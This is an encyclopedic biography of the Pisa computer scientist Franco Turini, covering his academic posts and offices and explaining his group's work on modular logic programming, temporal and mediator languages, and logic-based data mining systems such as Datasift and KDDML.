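# Franco Turini: from logic programming to data mining at the University of Pisa

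## Who is Franco Turini, and what did he do at the University of Pisa?

Franco Turini (born in Pisa in 1949) is an Italian computer scientist who graduated from the University of Pisa in 1973 and spent his career there until he retired in 2019. He first worked on programming languages, especially logic programs, which are sets of facts and if-then rules from which a computer derives their consequences. For example, a computer can derive that Anna is Carla's grandmother from the facts that Anna is Bruno's mother and Bruno is Carla's father, and the rule that a parent's mother is a grandmother. In the late 1990s Turini moved to data mining, the search for patterns in large data sets, and later used it to detect discrimination in records of past decisions. Since about 2018 he has also worked on explaining black-box models, whose way of reaching decisions is either hidden from their users or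 too complex for them to follow.

His paper titles show the order of these interests. CSAuthors, an online publication database, lists at least 143 of his papers from 1974 to 2025. One from 1975 presents MAGMA-LISP, a "machine language" for artificial intelligence. *Modular Logic Programming* followed in 1994, a paper on mining supermarket sales data in 1999, and *Discrimination-aware data mining* in 2008. The first titles containing "black box" date from 2018.

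### From student to full professor

Turini took his degree in *Scienze dell'Informazione* (information sciences), Italy's first degree programme in computer science, which was only four years old when he finished. According to *Informatica50, ciclo a Pisa per festeggiare il mezzo secolo del primo corso* (2019), a university press release carried by gonews.it, the mathematicians Alessandro Faedo and Gianfranco Capriz founded the programme. Faedo was the rector (the elected head of the university), and Capriz directed an information-processing institute of the CNR, Italy's National Research Council. Pisa was a natural place for the programme because the city had already built Italy's first scientific computer, the *Calcolatrice Elettronica Pisana*, at the suggestion of the physicist Enrico Fermi. Italy's president inaugurated it in 1961.

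The paperwork for the degree took most of 1968. The University of Pisa's archive page *1969* includes extracts from the minutes of the academic senate in March and the board of directors in April, a draft of the rector's letter to the ministry in May, and the minister's letter of December. The programme opened on 17 November 1969, when Turini was twenty.

Turini belongs to the Pisa KDD Lab (KDD stands for knowledge discovery in databases). The lab's online profile of him, *Turini Franco*, lists his 1973 degree as a *laurea*, the ordinary Italian university degree, awarded *summa cum laude*. His entry in the Mathematics Genealogy Project, *Franco Turini*, lists a PhD from Pisa in the same year. The project is an online family tree of advisers and students. The PhD is an error, or perhaps just the result of fitting an Italian degree into an American category. Italy had no doctorate in computer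 science until Pisa started one in 1983, according to gonews.it's history of the programme.

The best source for Turini's academic posts is the University of Pisa's *I professori ordinari della Facoltà di Scienze M.F.N.*, a register of the science faculty's full professors from 1859 to 2012. He became an assistant in the academic year 1977/78 and an associate professor on 1 August 1980. The 1980 date is probably administrative, since a physicist, a chemist and an anatomist in the same register became associate professors on the same day. He became a full professor on 31 October 1987, first as *professore straordinario*, a probationary grade that normally lasted three years, and then as a confirmed *professore ordinario* from 2 November 1990. Either 1987 or 1990 can therefore be given as the start of his full professorship.

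His entry lists no post between his degree and 1977. He was publishing by 1974, so he was presumably doing research in some capacity. His near contemporary Giuseppe Attardi spent those same years at Pisa on a contract, but it is unknown whether Turini had a similar one.

Turini spent two years in the United States while he was still an assistant at Pisa. According to his KDD Lab profile, he was a visiting scientist at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh in 1978–1979 and at IBM's research centre in San Jose, California, in 1979–1980. He was also a visiting professor at the University of Utah in Salt Lake City in 1992–1993. The profile doesn't describe his work at any of the three, and his publication list has no entries from 1980 to 1982 that might show what he did at IBM.

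From 1990 to 1993 Turini was also responsible for a national programme on "new generation languages", which the CNR funded. He coordinated one area of Compulog II, a European project on computational logic. That area covered programs that reason about other programs, and forms of reasoning in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion. He also edited a book, *Meta-logics and Logic Programming*, with the computer scientist Krzysztof Apt, and chaired the programme of a 1994 workshop on the same subject.

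Neither the University of Pisa's register nor the lab's profile lists the courses Turini taught. The register names courses for many of his colleagues because, under the older system, a teacher could hold an *incarico*, an appointment to teach one named subject. The register lists no such appointment for Turini. His chair was in *Informatica*, the label for the whole discipline.

### The offices he held

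Turini's first important office was president of the council for the degree in *Scienze dell'Informazione* (information sciences), the programme in which he had trained. He held it from 1988 to 1991. The council is the body of teachers that plans and runs the courses. In the same three years he also presided over the standing conference of presidents of information sciences programmes at Italian universities.

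Turini then founded GRIN, a national group of university teachers of computer science, and was its first president, from 1994 to 1996. It later grew to more than 700 members, according to *Il ruolo dell'informatica per lo sviluppo del sistema Italia*, a GRIN policy note on computing and the Italian economy. GRIN also began certifying computer science degrees with a quality label, which Enrico Nardelli, a later president, presented in a 2006 talk, *Il Bollino GRIN*. Nardelli argued that teaching students "the computer" is not enough, because the machines of the time would be prehistoric in twenty years, and that a degree has to rest on concepts that last. The talk came a decade after Turini's presidency, so he deserves credit for the organisation but not necessarily for the label.

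He then directed the Department of Computer Science twice, from 1996 to 2002 and from 2010 to 2016. The department descends from the institute that Pisa set up in 1969 alongside the degree. During his first term, from 1997, he also presided over the board that brought together the directors of all the university's departments. The second term fits the record of his successor: Ferrari, in *Curriculum vitae et studiorum*, dates his own directorship from 1 November 2016. (This is Gian-Luigi Ferrari, another Pisa graduate in the subject.)

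In 2011 Turini sat on the commission for the university's statute and joined the academic senate. The senate deals with matters ranging from new degree programmes, as the minutes of March 1968 show, to individual honours. Some department directors sat in the senate by virtue of their office, including a late colleague whom the rector remembered in a speech the University of Pisa published. Turini was a director at the time, so he may have gained his seat the same way, but the KDD Lab profile gives only the year he joined.

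From 2006 to 2010 Turini was a member of the commission for FIRB, through which the Italian ministry of universities and research funded basic research. He was also president of the Consorzio Pisa Ricerche, a local research consortium, in 2003, and president of the Centro Studi Enriques, a study centre in Livorno, from 2005.

It is much easier to establish that Turini held these offices than to find out what he did with them. The profile has titles and dates but no decisions: no courses opened, no appointments, no budgets. His publication list does show that administration did not stop his research. It has 26 entries from 1996 to 2002 and 31 from 2010 to 2016, and his first data mining papers came out in 1999, in the middle of his first term as director. He changed fields while he was running the department. (Nearly all these papers have co-authors, so the numbers say more about an active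 group than about one man's working hours.)

In 2007 the university awarded him the *Ordine del Cherubino* (Order of the Cherub), which dates from the first half of the nineteenth century. According to a speech from the University of Pisa, it is the only honour the university gives its own teachers. The university's *Regolamento per il conferimento dell'Ordine del Cherubino* (2012) requires candidates to have ten years as full professors, scholarly distinction and a record of significant office within the university, and normally limits awards to ten a year. Turini received his award before these rules were issued, but he would have met the requirements on service and office in 2007.

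### Teachers, students and colleagues

The Mathematics Genealogy Project lists Ugo Montanari as Turini's adviser. The faculty register often names a professor's thesis supervisor but lists none for Turini, so the claim depends on the genealogy site. The claim is plausible, and Turini published a piece called *The Semantics of Ugo Montanari* in 2008.

The same genealogy site lists two students of Turini's, Dino Pedreschi and Fosca Giannotti. Pedreschi became a professor in the same department and worked with Turini on logic programming and data mining. The site dates Pedreschi's doctorate to 1988, but KDD Lab's *Pedreschi Dino* gives 1987, which is the better date because the lab is his own. Giannotti's entry has no year. Since the site counts Turini's *laurea* as a doctorate, it may have done the same with Giannotti's degree, and "student" here could mean only that Turini supervised a *laurea*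 thesis.

Pedreschi and Giannotti lead the KDD Lab, a joint venture of the university and a CNR institute that was one of the earliest research groups devoted to data mining. While at the CNR, Giannotti also led a project on explaining automated decisions, funded by the European Research Council. Salvatore Ruggieri, a senior member of the lab, worked with Turini on discrimination and explanation. Ruggieri took a doctorate in 1999 with a prize-winning thesis in theoretical computer science and is now a full professor at Pisa. He works on algorithmic fairness and explainable AI, according to the University of Pisa's *Salvatore Ruggieri*. In 2020 he was programme co-chair of the main conference on fairness in computing.

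Two other colleagues, Antonio Brogi and Paolo Mancarella, belong mainly to the logic programming years. They wrote *Modular Logic Programming* with Pedreschi and Turini, on building large logic programs out of smaller ones. Mancarella had moved to Pisa in 1977 because of the degree in *Scienze dell'Informazione*, and later became rector. He is called rector in gonews.it's 2019 article and in his *Intervento del rettore Paolo Mancarella alla cerimonia di conferimento dell'Ordine del Cherubino*, a speech at the ceremony for the 2018 and 2019 awards. In another speech, which the University of Pisa published in autumn 2022, he looked back on almost six years in office and recalled that in April 2017 he had been rector for five months. His term therefore began around November 2016, just as Turini's second term as director ended.

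### Retirement and the title of emeritus

Turini retired on 1 November 2019, according to the faculty register, a few months after he turned seventy. Attardi, who is a year younger, retired exactly a year later, so Turini appears to have retired at the ordinary age limit. The KDD Lab profile still describes him as "currently a full professor" and lists an office and telephone number, but it is out of date. Much of its text is very old, and it gives as "recent" his book with Apt, which came out in the mid-1990s.

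He continued his research after he retired. CSAuthors has ten entries for him from 2020 onwards, two of them versions of the same survey on bias in AI systems. The latest, from January 2025, is a study of what legal experts need from explanations of automated decisions under European data protection law.

Retirement alone would not make Turini an emeritus professor. In English the word often means little more than "retired", but in Italy it is a title that must be conferred, and it has been part of Italian law since 1933. The University of Pisa's *Regolamento per il conferimento del titolo di professore emerito* (2012) reserves it for retired professors with at least twenty years as *ordinario* (full professor) and an exemplary record. The rector consults the department directors and proposes names to the academic senate, normally no more than six a year. If the senate agrees, the full professors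 of the candidate's last department vote, and the rector sends the papers to the minister. An emeritus professor may continue research at no cost to the university and may teach without pay.

On paper, Turini was a strong candidate for the title of professor emeritus. He had been an *ordinario* (full professor) for 29 years, and the rules give preference to holders of the Cherubino and to people who have held high office in the university. But no known act of the university confers the title on him. In speeches at the 2021 and 2022 award ceremonies, the rector greeted the new emeriti without naming them. The faculty register marks some professors, including the physicist Giuseppe Franco Bassani, as "Professore emerito", but not Turini. The missing note is weaker evidence than it seems, because the register also omits his Cherubino, although it lists the award for several of his colleagues.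 Since the title is unconfirmed, "retired full professor" is the safe description.

Pisa University Press published a short story about Turini's life and work by the crime novelist Marco Malvaldi, with a cover by the cartoonist Tuono Pettinato. The only known record of the story is a notice on the KDD Lab page, which omits its title and year.

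## How did his group build logic programs out of smaller ones?

Turini came to logic programming from the design of languages for artificial intelligence (AI). Many AI programs of the 1970s searched for solutions by trying one option and, if it failed, going back to try another. Computer scientists call such a program nondeterministic, because its code gives the options without specifying which one to take. If the language fixes the search order, a programmer who knows a better one can't use it.

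Montangero, Pacini and Turini (1975), in *MAGMA-LISP*, extended Lisp with a tree of "contexts", each an independent environment holding one unfinished attempt. Programmers could choose which attempts to drop, which to explore and in what order. They called the system a "machine language" because it provided this tree with little added, so that other people could build AI languages on it. Storing many attempts takes memory, but they reported that reclaiming unused memory took little longer than in ordinary Lisp. The University of Pisa's *MAGMA-Lisp Workbench* is an online repository for recovering the source code.

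By 1977 the group had turned the tree into a programming style with two levels. At the "attempt" level, the programmer describes how to extend a partial solution. At the "choice" level, a separate function picks which alternative to pursue next at each branching point, so the programmer can change the strategy by changing that function. In a route finder, for example, the attempt level would add one road to a route, and the choice level would pick the shortest route so far.

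The successor to MAGMA-LISP was Magma2, according to the online computing dictionary FOLDOC (*MagmaLISP*, 1995). Turini described Magma2 in an IBM research report in February 1980, so it was at least part of his work during his year in San Jose, and he published a journal article on it in 1984. In a related 1983 article, he proposed treating control as other designers were treating data types. A programmer would build a complex search method from a few primitives, then hide its construction so that others could use it as if it were part of the language. His later work on logic programs also relied mainly on a small set of primitives and a way of hiding things.

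### The problem of modules

A logic program has an unusually simple meaning. It is the set of all facts that follow from the program, called its least model, and it does not depend on the order of the rules. But a large program needs parts that different people can write and reuse, and a complex module system could easily obscure this meaning. In *Modular Logic Programming*, Brogi, Mancarella and colleagues (1994) set out to provide the usual features of modules (hidden parts, imports and exports, hierarchies) through a few operations on ordinary programs.

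The general idea of building logic programs out of smaller ones was already about a decade old. Richard O'Keefe had proposed an algebra for constructing logic programs in 1985, and Mancarella and Pedreschi published another in 1988. CSAuthors lists a 1986 paper by Turini called *Cooperating Logic Theories*.

Combined programs can derive facts that none of their parts derives alone, so the meaning of a combined program can't be defined by pooling the facts that its parts derive. Suppose program P contains only the rule "a if b", and program Q contains only the fact "b". Alone, P derives nothing and Q derives b, but a program with both lines derives a and b.

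A cleverer way of pooling the results would not help either. Replace P with a program whose only rule is "a if c". It also derives nothing alone, so its least model is the same as P's, but together with Q it derives only b. *MuTACLP* (Baldan, Mancarella and colleagues), a later paper that Turini co-wrote, uses a similar pair of programs to make this point. *Fully abstract compositional semantics for logic programs* (Gaifman and Shapiro, 1989) had already criticised the standard meaning for treating programs as equivalent when it should distinguish them.

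### The operations, one by one

The Pisa group's solution was to take a different object as the meaning of a program: its immediate consequence operator, T. This is the function that maps a set of known facts to all facts the program derives from them in one step. Asirelli, Renso and Turini (1998), in *The Constraint Operator of MedLan*, give the standard definition, which dates from 1976. In words, for a program P and a set of facts I:

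T(P)(I) = every fact A for which P has a rule "A if B₁, …, Bₙ" with all of B₁, …, Bₙ in I.

If a rule contains variables, the definition covers every way of filling them in. A fact is a rule with no conditions, so it is in the result whatever I is. Applying T repeatedly, starting from the empty set, yields the least model.

T keeps exactly the information that the least model loses. P is the rule "a if b", so its T gives a when b is in I and nothing otherwise. For the program "a if c", T gives a when c is in I. The two functions differ even though neither program derives anything alone.

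**Union** puts the rules of two programs together:

T(P ∪ Q)(I) = T(P)(I) ∪ T(Q)(I).

In the example, the first application of T(P ∪ Q) to the empty set gives b, which comes from Q. The second gives a and b, because b satisfies the condition of P's rule. A third application adds nothing, so the combined program derives a and b, as it should.

**Intersection** keeps only the steps that both programs allow:

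T(P ∩ Q)(I) = T(P)(I) ∩ T(Q)(I).

The intersection of two programs merges rules that have the same conclusion by joining their conditions. Suppose a sales department's program has the rule "discount if regular customer" and the accounts department's has "discount if bills paid". Their intersection has the single rule "discount if regular customer and bills paid". If the sales program also contains the fact "regular customer" and the accounts program the fact "bills paid", each derives the discount on its own, but their intersection derives nothing, because neither condition follows from both programs.

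**Encapsulation** closes a program to outside facts while leaving its conclusions available. With enc(P) for the encapsulated program, the equation is

T(enc(P))(I) = the least model of P, whatever I is.

Combining enc(P) with Q derives only b, because P's least model is empty and enc(P) therefore contributes nothing at any step. P's rule can no longer use Q's fact. Encapsulating Q instead has no effect in this example, since Q derives b on its own and P's rule can still use b to derive a.

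**Import** lets one program use another's conclusions without passing them on. Brogi, Mancarella and colleagues (1992), in *Meta for Modularizing Logic Programming*, define a module as a pair of programs, one visible and one hidden. If P is the visible part and Q the hidden part, an equation with this effect is

T(P importing Q)(I) = T(P)(I ∪ the least model of Q).

P's rule uses b, one of Q's conclusions, to derive a. The module yields a but not b, so a programmer could rewrite Q without affecting the module's users, as long as Q still provides the conclusions P uses.

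These equations make the meaning compositional, which means that the T of any combination depends only on the T of each part. Asirelli and colleagues credit Brogi's 1993 doctoral thesis with proving that the meaning is also fully abstract for a set of operations that includes union and intersection. Under full abstraction, two programs differ in meaning only if there is some combination from which different facts are derived when one program replaces the other.

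Whether T is fully abstract depends on the operations allowed. Under union alone it isn't, because the rule "a if a" never adds a fact, yet its T differs from that of an empty program. Import makes the difference observable, because a module with "a if a" as its visible part and "a" as its hidden part yields a, while one with the same hidden part and an empty visible part yields nothing. Gaifman and Shapiro had already pointed out that each choice of compositions and observable results determines its own fully abstract equivalence. T's full abstraction also doesn't automatically carry over to other languages. Molina-Bravo and Pimentel (2002), in *Composing Programs in a Rewriting Logic for Declarative Programming*, adapted the Pisa approach to a language that mixes functions with logic, and found that T was still compositional but no longer fully abstract.

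### Two ways to run a combined program

Brogi and colleagues implemented the operations in two ways. One is a metainterpreter, a logic program that takes other logic programs as data and runs them. The basic version, which programmers call "vanilla" because it is so plain, has three rules. An empty goal succeeds. A goal with two parts succeeds if both parts succeed. A goal with one part succeeds if it is the conclusion of a rule whose conditions succeed.

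Baldan and colleagues define program composition with only a few more rules. A rule belongs to the union of two programs if it belongs to either one. It belongs to their intersection if both programs have a rule with its conclusion and its conditions combine those of the two rules. Suppose P contains "a if b" and Q contains the fact b. To prove a in P ∪ Q, the metainterpreter finds "a if b" in P, then searches both programs for b and finds it in Q. It never builds the combined program. Encapsulation needs just one rule of a different kind, which counts a fact as part of enc(P) if the metainterpreter can prove it from P alone.

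Programs that reason about programs are also the subject of Turini's 1995 book with Apt.

A metainterpreter is easy to check against the equations but adds a layer of interpretation to every step. The other implementation therefore compiles a combination into one ordinary program by changing names. To encapsulate P, for instance, a compiler can rename its rule to "a1 if b1" and add the linking rules "a if a1" and "b if b1". Q's fact b doesn't match b1, so the renamed rule never applies, but the linking rules still make any conclusions P reaches on its own available to the rest of the program.

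Renaming also avoids a problem with infinite programs. Encapsulation in effect replaces a program with a list of its conclusions, which may be infinite. For example, two rules are enough to define all the whole numbers. Molina-Bravo and Pimentel describe how the Pisa algebra adds system-generated names and a hidden part so that every combination has a finite translation.

Brogi and colleagues proved both implementations sound, which means that any fact they compute follows under the definitions. A sound implementation can still miss some facts. For the later language MuTACLP, which has union and intersection, Baldan and colleagues proved the metainterpreter both sound and complete, so it can also prove every fact the T equations yield.

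### The rival approach

Other researchers put the structure inside the language, so that a rule can contain a goal such as "prove a while assuming b", and the assumption disappears once the proof is over. In their survey *Modularity in Logic Programming*, Bugliesi, Lamma and Mello (1994) traced the division between the two approaches to two aims. Composition operators serve "programming-in-the-large", the assembly of separate components, while scoping constructs serve "programming-in-the-small", where a programmer wants local assumptions and hidden names within a piece of code.

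The main advantage of the operators is that they leave the rules unchanged. Any existing logic program can be used, its theory still holds, and the same program can go into one union and a different intersection with no change to its text. Scoping needs a richer logic, and designers have to settle questions that the operators avoid. Two of these, described in *Structuring logic programs* (1994), are whether visibility depends on where a block stands in the text or on what is running at the time, and whether blocks are open or closed. The paper uses modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility, to express the various answers in one framework.

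The case for scoping is that programmers often need structure in the middle of a computation, and that logic can then explain what hiding means. Scoping can also be practical. *An Approach to Modularity and Separate Compilation in Logic Programming*, by Holte and Nadathur, describes a module system for the language λProlog that can compile modules separately. A signature declares what a module shows to the outside and so controls access to its code, and the logic's own quantifiers account for hiding.

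The two approaches overlap. Bugliesi and colleagues showed that many scoping constructs, though not all, can be translated into composition operators. This favours the operators as a common theory, but not necessarily as a way to write programs. The Pisa group later moved some way towards the other approach, with a language in which a rule can send a goal to another program. Commercial systems mostly did something simpler than either. Karali and Halatsis report in *A Refinement of Import/Export Declarations in Modular Logic Programming and its Semantics* that most commercial versions of Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, offered modules with import and export declarations, and that real applications needed finer control.

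### Negation, databases and time

The equations above cover only rules with positive conditions. Negation complicates them because a new fact can invalidate an old conclusion. The program "a if not b" derives a on its own, but not in union with Q. In *The Use of Renaming in Composing General Programs*, Brogi and Turini (1998) handled such programs with a three-valued logic, in which a statement can be true, false or undefined. They also added a renaming operation for combining programs that use different names for the same thing, and showed how to turn any combination into a single standard program.

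Databases were a natural use for this work, since organisations often want to query several together without merging them. MedLan is a language for writing mediators, programs that stand between databases and their users. It came out of a three-year project between two CNR institutes and Turini's department, which Asirelli (1998) described in *KINE*. MedLan's new operation, called constraint, uses one program to restrict another. Where the restricting program has a rule for a fact, that fact must follow from both programs. The rest of the restricted program stays the same, whereas intersection would have removed it.

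Asirelli and colleagues illustrated the constraint operation with two small staff databases, one of which had no column for departments. "Wrapper" programs put both into the same format, and a union combined them. A security program then restricted the result so that only two of the eight users, those with a particular clearance, could read the records. This toy example is not quite the multilevel security that the paper discusses, in which people with higher clearances could normally read the records too. The paper's more technical contribution is a faster way to compute the answers. At each step, the system uses only rules with at least one condition among the facts found in the previous step. This method works only for programs without negation.

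Regulations come from different authorities and apply from particular dates, so working with them meant representing time. In *Time in a Multi-theory Logical Framework* (1997), Mancarella and Turini attached to each rule the period in which it holds, and tried this on two business regulations. The method was too crude for a rule that applies every Wednesday, or for an event that happened at some unknown moment in an afternoon. MuTACLP, published in 2002, instead attaches times to individual facts. It builds on constraint logic programming, which adds conditions such as numerical inequalities to logic programming and uses a solver to handle them.

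Baldan and colleagues give cinema ticket prices as one example. From 1997 an Italian regulation set the price at 8,000 lire on Wednesdays and 12,000 on other days. One program contains the two prices, each with the condition that the date is 1 January 1997 or later. A separate program contains the calendar, which consists of the last Wednesday of 1996, 25 December, and a rule that seven days after a Wednesday is another Wednesday. To find the price for 8 January 1997, the system takes the union of the two programs, applies the calendar rule twice from 25 December, and gets 8,000 lire. If the government changed the prices, only the first program would need editing.

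Intersection can widen an estimate of when something happened, although an investigator might expect two clues to narrow it. In another of their examples, a man is found dead at 10 pm. The doctor's program puts his death between 8 and 9, and the detective's, which relies on unanswered telephone calls, puts it between 7 and 8. Intersection keeps only what follows from both programs, and the most precise statement that follows from both is that he died between 7 and 9.

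The group also applied both languages to geography. In *MuTACLP*, Mancarella and Turini (2000) proposed using their language to query geographical information systems, which store and analyse maps, and to connect different systems. In *Using MedLan to integrate geographical data*, Asirelli, Renso and Turini (2000) combined such a system with a database of rules to find the best habitat for wild boars in part of Tuscany.

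## How did a logic programmer come to data mining?

Turini came to data mining through deductive databases, which answer queries by applying logical rules to stored facts. CSAuthors lists four of his papers from 1995 to 1997 with "deductive databases" in the title. These continued his work on combining and restricting logic programs. In 1999 he and his colleagues extended this work to systems that used one query language both to find rules in data (induction) and to reason with those rules (deduction).

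### The Pisa KDD Lab

Turini did this work with the KDD Lab, whose starting date is uncertain. The lab's profile of one of its leaders, *Giannotti Fosca*, gives 1994 as the founding year. NoBIAS, a research project with Pisa as a partner, gives 1996. The lab's home page dates the group's first approach to data mining to 1999. These dates may mark different events, since a group working on logic databases could have existed for years before it turned to mining. The publications best fit 1999 as the start of the mining work. Dino Pedreschi announced the lab's website in the newsletter KDnuggets in July 1999, in a notice titled *new web site*.

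The lab belongs jointly to the university's computer science department and an institute of the CNR, and has an address at each. In 1999 the institute was CNUCE, originally a national computing centre for universities. According to ISTI-CNR, Alessandro Faedo, the rector who helped found Pisa's computer science degree, promoted CNUCE's creation in 1965. The CNR later merged CNUCE with another institute to form ISTI, the lab's present partner. On the group's 1999 supermarket paper, Fosca Giannotti and Giuseppe Manco listed CNUCE as their affiliation, while Pedreschi, Turini and Mirco Nanni listed the university department.

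Giannotti and Pedreschi lead the lab, according to their profiles there. The CNR's page, *Knowledge Discovery and Data Mining (KDD)*, now lists Nanni as head, perhaps because Giannotti has moved to the Scuola Normale Superiore, another university in Pisa. None of these pages names the founders. Turini's profile lists him among the lab's people but gives him no office. He was directing the department in 1999, but no known record credits him with arranging the partnership. His documented role is as a researcher and co-author.

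The group's choice of language, LDL++, also points to Giannotti and Pedreschi. LDL++ was a deductive database system from MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas. Giannotti was a visiting scientist at MCC in 1989–1990, while Pedreschi was at the University of Texas in the same city. Both visited the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) in 1995, and UCLA hosted the system's documentation by 1998, according to the references in *The Deductive Database System LDL++*. They probably brought LDL++ to Pisa, where Turini's experience with logic programs made him a natural collaborator.

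### Rules that nobody wrote

A deductive database uses rules to derive facts that it doesn't store. Suppose a supermarket's database lists oranges under fruit and fruit under food. Two rules define "is a kind of": X is a kind of Y if X is listed under Y, or if X is listed under some Z that is a kind of Y. The second rule can use its own results, so it works for any number of levels. The database can then derive that an orange is a kind of food, and an analyst can ask for all food sales without naming every product.

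But somebody has to write those rules. Data mining can find regularities that nobody has written down, and the simplest example is the association rule, "baskets with X tend to have Y". Take five baskets:

| Basket | Contents |
|---|---|
| 1 | pasta, tomatoes, milk |
| 2 | pasta, tomatoes |
| 3 | pasta, tomatoes, bread |
| 4 | pasta, bread |
| 5 | milk, bread |

Support is the share of baskets that contain both sides of a rule. Three of the five baskets contain both pasta and tomatoes, so the rule "pasta → tomatoes" has a support of 60%. Confidence is the share of baskets with the left side that also have the right side. Four baskets contain pasta and three of those contain tomatoes, so the confidence is 75%. The reverse rule, "tomatoes → pasta", has the same support but a confidence of 100%, because every basket with tomatoes also has pasta.

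High confidence alone doesn't make a rule interesting. Tomatoes are in 60% of all the baskets, so knowing that a customer bought pasta raises the estimated chance that they also bought tomatoes only from 60% to 75%.

### Mining supermarket sales

The group tried its ideas on real sales data in Datasift, a prototype built with COOP Toscana Lazio, a division of a large Italian supermarket company. In *Integration of Deduction and Induction for Mining Supermarket Sales Data*, Giannotti, Manco and colleagues (1999) argued that association rules are too low-level to guide marketing by themselves. A manager who wants to know whether a promotion has changed customers' habits can't find out from a list of products that sell together. The group called the higher-level answers to such questions "business rules".

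An analysis in Datasift has three steps. First, the analyst prepares the data with ordinary logical rules. These can divide the baskets by date, leave out plastic bags, or replace each product with its category so that the system looks for links between fruit and pasta instead of oranges and spaghetti.

Giannotti and colleagues showed that a simple version of the next step, the mining itself, needs only two LDL++ rules. One counts the baskets that contain each pair of products, and the other keeps the pairs found in at least two baskets. They acknowledged that this was slow. For serious use, the analyst writes a rule that specifies the data, a minimum support and a minimum confidence, and LDL++ passes the work to a specialised mining program. The program returns a table in which each row gives an association rule's two sides, support and confidence.

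The last step is deduction. Because the mined rules are now ordinary facts in the database, the analyst can write further rules about them. To find habits that began with a promotion and outlasted it, the analyst mines the periods before, during and after it separately, then asks a query that looks like this in simplified notation:

lasting(X, Y) if mined(during, X, Y) and mined(after, X, Y) and not mined(before, X, Y).

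If "pasta → tomatoes" passes the thresholds during and after the promotion but not before it, the query returns that rule. This is useful evidence, but it doesn't show that the promotion caused the change. The season could have caused it, or the rule could have been just under a threshold before the promotion and just over it once the promotion began.

Other queries followed the same pattern. One kept only the rules that still held one level up the product hierarchy, so "oranges → spaghetti" would be kept if "fruit → pasta" also held. Another tracked a rule over time. In the COOP data, the link between pasta and fresh cheese held over the whole period but peaked on 1 December 1997 and dropped sharply the next day. A third ranked rules by the total value of the baskets they applied to. The top rule involved more than twice as much money as the lowest-ranked one, a difference that frequency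 alone would not have shown.

Rival researchers were adding mining commands to SQL, the standard language for databases. Giannotti and colleagues argued that logic was more expressive, because one notation covered the data, the constraints, the mined rules and the business rules. Companies already used SQL, which gave it a practical advantage. Datasift partly addressed this by reading from commercial databases and showing its results in a web browser or Microsoft Excel.

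The same researchers considered Datasift effective for COOP's market analysts, but did not report its running times or any effect on sales. They named efficiency as a main concern, since deductive databases were typically slow and supermarkets produce huge amounts of data. Each new kind of analysis also required changes to the user interface. Analysts could run the ready-made business rules themselves, but an expert generally had to translate a new question into logic.

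The group presented a more general version of the idea as a "knowledge discovery support environment", in which an analyst could prepare data, mine it and evaluate the results in one language. In *Experiences with a logic-based knowledge discovery support environment* (1999), Giannotti, Manco and colleagues applied it to supermarket baskets and to planning audits for fraud detection. In *Using deduction for intelligent data analysis*, also from 1999, the group called its design a compromise between "loose" coupling, in which an analyst exports data to a separate mining program and brings the results back, and "tight" coupling, in which the database does the mining itself. To the analyst, the Pisa language looked tightly coupled, but a separate program could do the heavy counting.

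### Putting the algorithm into the language

When an outside program does the mining, the analyst's rules can affect what goes in and what happens to the results, but not the search itself. If a supermarket wants only links between different categories, the program may still count every pair of fruits, and the query then discards them. To address this, the group described the mining algorithm within the logic language, as a kind of aggregate.

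An aggregate turns many records into one result, as a sum does with a column of numbers. In a user-defined aggregate, the programmer specifies how to start, how to update the result with each record, and what to return at the end. *Querying inductive databases via logic-based user-defined aggregates* (Giannotti and Manco, 1999) treats mining as a user-defined aggregate that takes baskets as input and returns association rules.

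A sum needs only one pass through the data, but many mining algorithms need several. The standard example is Apriori, which Rakesh Agrawal and Ramakrishnan Srikant published in 1994. It relies on the fact that a set of products can't be more common than any product in it. Suppose the minimum support for the five baskets above is three baskets. The first pass finds pasta in four baskets, tomatoes in three, bread in three and milk in two, so Apriori drops milk. The second pass counts only the three pairs that remain possible, instead of all six. Pasta and tomatoes are together in three baskets, pasta and bread in two, and tomatoes and bread in one. Only the first pair meets the minimum, so there are no larger sets to try.

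In *Declarative knowledge extraction with iterative user-defined aggregates* (2000), Giannotti and Manco extended aggregates to cover such tasks. An iterative aggregate can go through the data again, using the results of the previous pass. Turini joined them for a case study in 2001 and a journal article in 2004.

In that article, *Specifying Mining Algorithms with Iterative User-Defined Aggregates*, Giannotti, Manco and Turini (2004) gave every iterative aggregate the same outline, in which the programmer defines the individual steps. They used it to write a version of Apriori. A supermarket that wanted only links between products in different categories could add that condition to the step that proposes new pairs and leave the rest of the algorithm unchanged. The algorithm would then never count two fruits together.

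This at least partly answered the earlier worry about speed. The three researchers claimed that programmers could use the full power of logical rules without losing performance, and backed this up with comparisons. Users still have to understand the algorithm well enough to know which step to change. *Towards a Logic Query Language for Data Mining*, another 2004 paper by the same three researchers, extended the use of aggregates to other mining tasks, including classification (predicting which group a record belongs to) and clustering (grouping similar records).

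### KDDML: a whole analysis as one expression

Turini was also working on a second approach, based on XML, a text format that marks up data with nested tags. His first paper on an XML environment for the whole KDD process came out in 2000. In December 2002 Salvatore Ruggieri announced a free test version of the resulting system in *KDDML-MQL, KDD Markup Language*. The system's lower layer, KDDML, used XML. The upper layer, MQL, was a more compact language, which Turini described as algebraic in *MQL* (2003). *KDDML* (Romei, Ruggieri and Turini, 2006) is the main account of the lower layer.

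A KDDML query is itself an XML document. Each tag names an operation, its attributes set the options, and the elements inside it supply the data or models to work on, according to KDD Lab's *KDDML*. A simplified query, with invented tag names, could look like this:

```xml
<keep_rules min_confidence="0.8">
  <mine_rules algorithm="apriori" min_support="0.6">
    <remove_item name="plastic bag">
      <load_data source="baskets"/>
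    </remove_item>
  </mine_rules>
</keep_rules>
```

The system runs the innermost operation first. It loads the baskets, removes plastic bags, mines the association rules and keeps those with a confidence of at least 80%. For the five baskets above, mining finds "pasta → tomatoes" and "tomatoes → pasta", and the last operation keeps only the second. An analyst can change the algorithm or add a step without rewriting the rest, and can use the whole query inside a larger one.

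The earlier work on logic modules also built large programs by applying defined operations to small ones. In a union of two logic programs, however, either program's rules can use the other's facts at any step, whereas in KDDML an outer operation receives only the finished result of the operation inside it. The nearest equivalent among the logic modules is encapsulation, which makes a program's conclusions available to other programs but prevents it from using outside facts. This comparison is an interpretation, since the KDD Lab's description of KDDML doesn't mention the logic modules.

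Mining also has no equation like the one for unions of programs. Suppose a second shop has five baskets, none with tomatoes. Across both shops, pasta and tomatoes are together in three baskets out of ten, so the support of "pasta → tomatoes" falls from 60% to 30% and the rule no longer meets the 60% threshold. To find the rules for both shops together, an analyst has to combine the baskets or the counts, because pooling the rules from each shop isn't enough.

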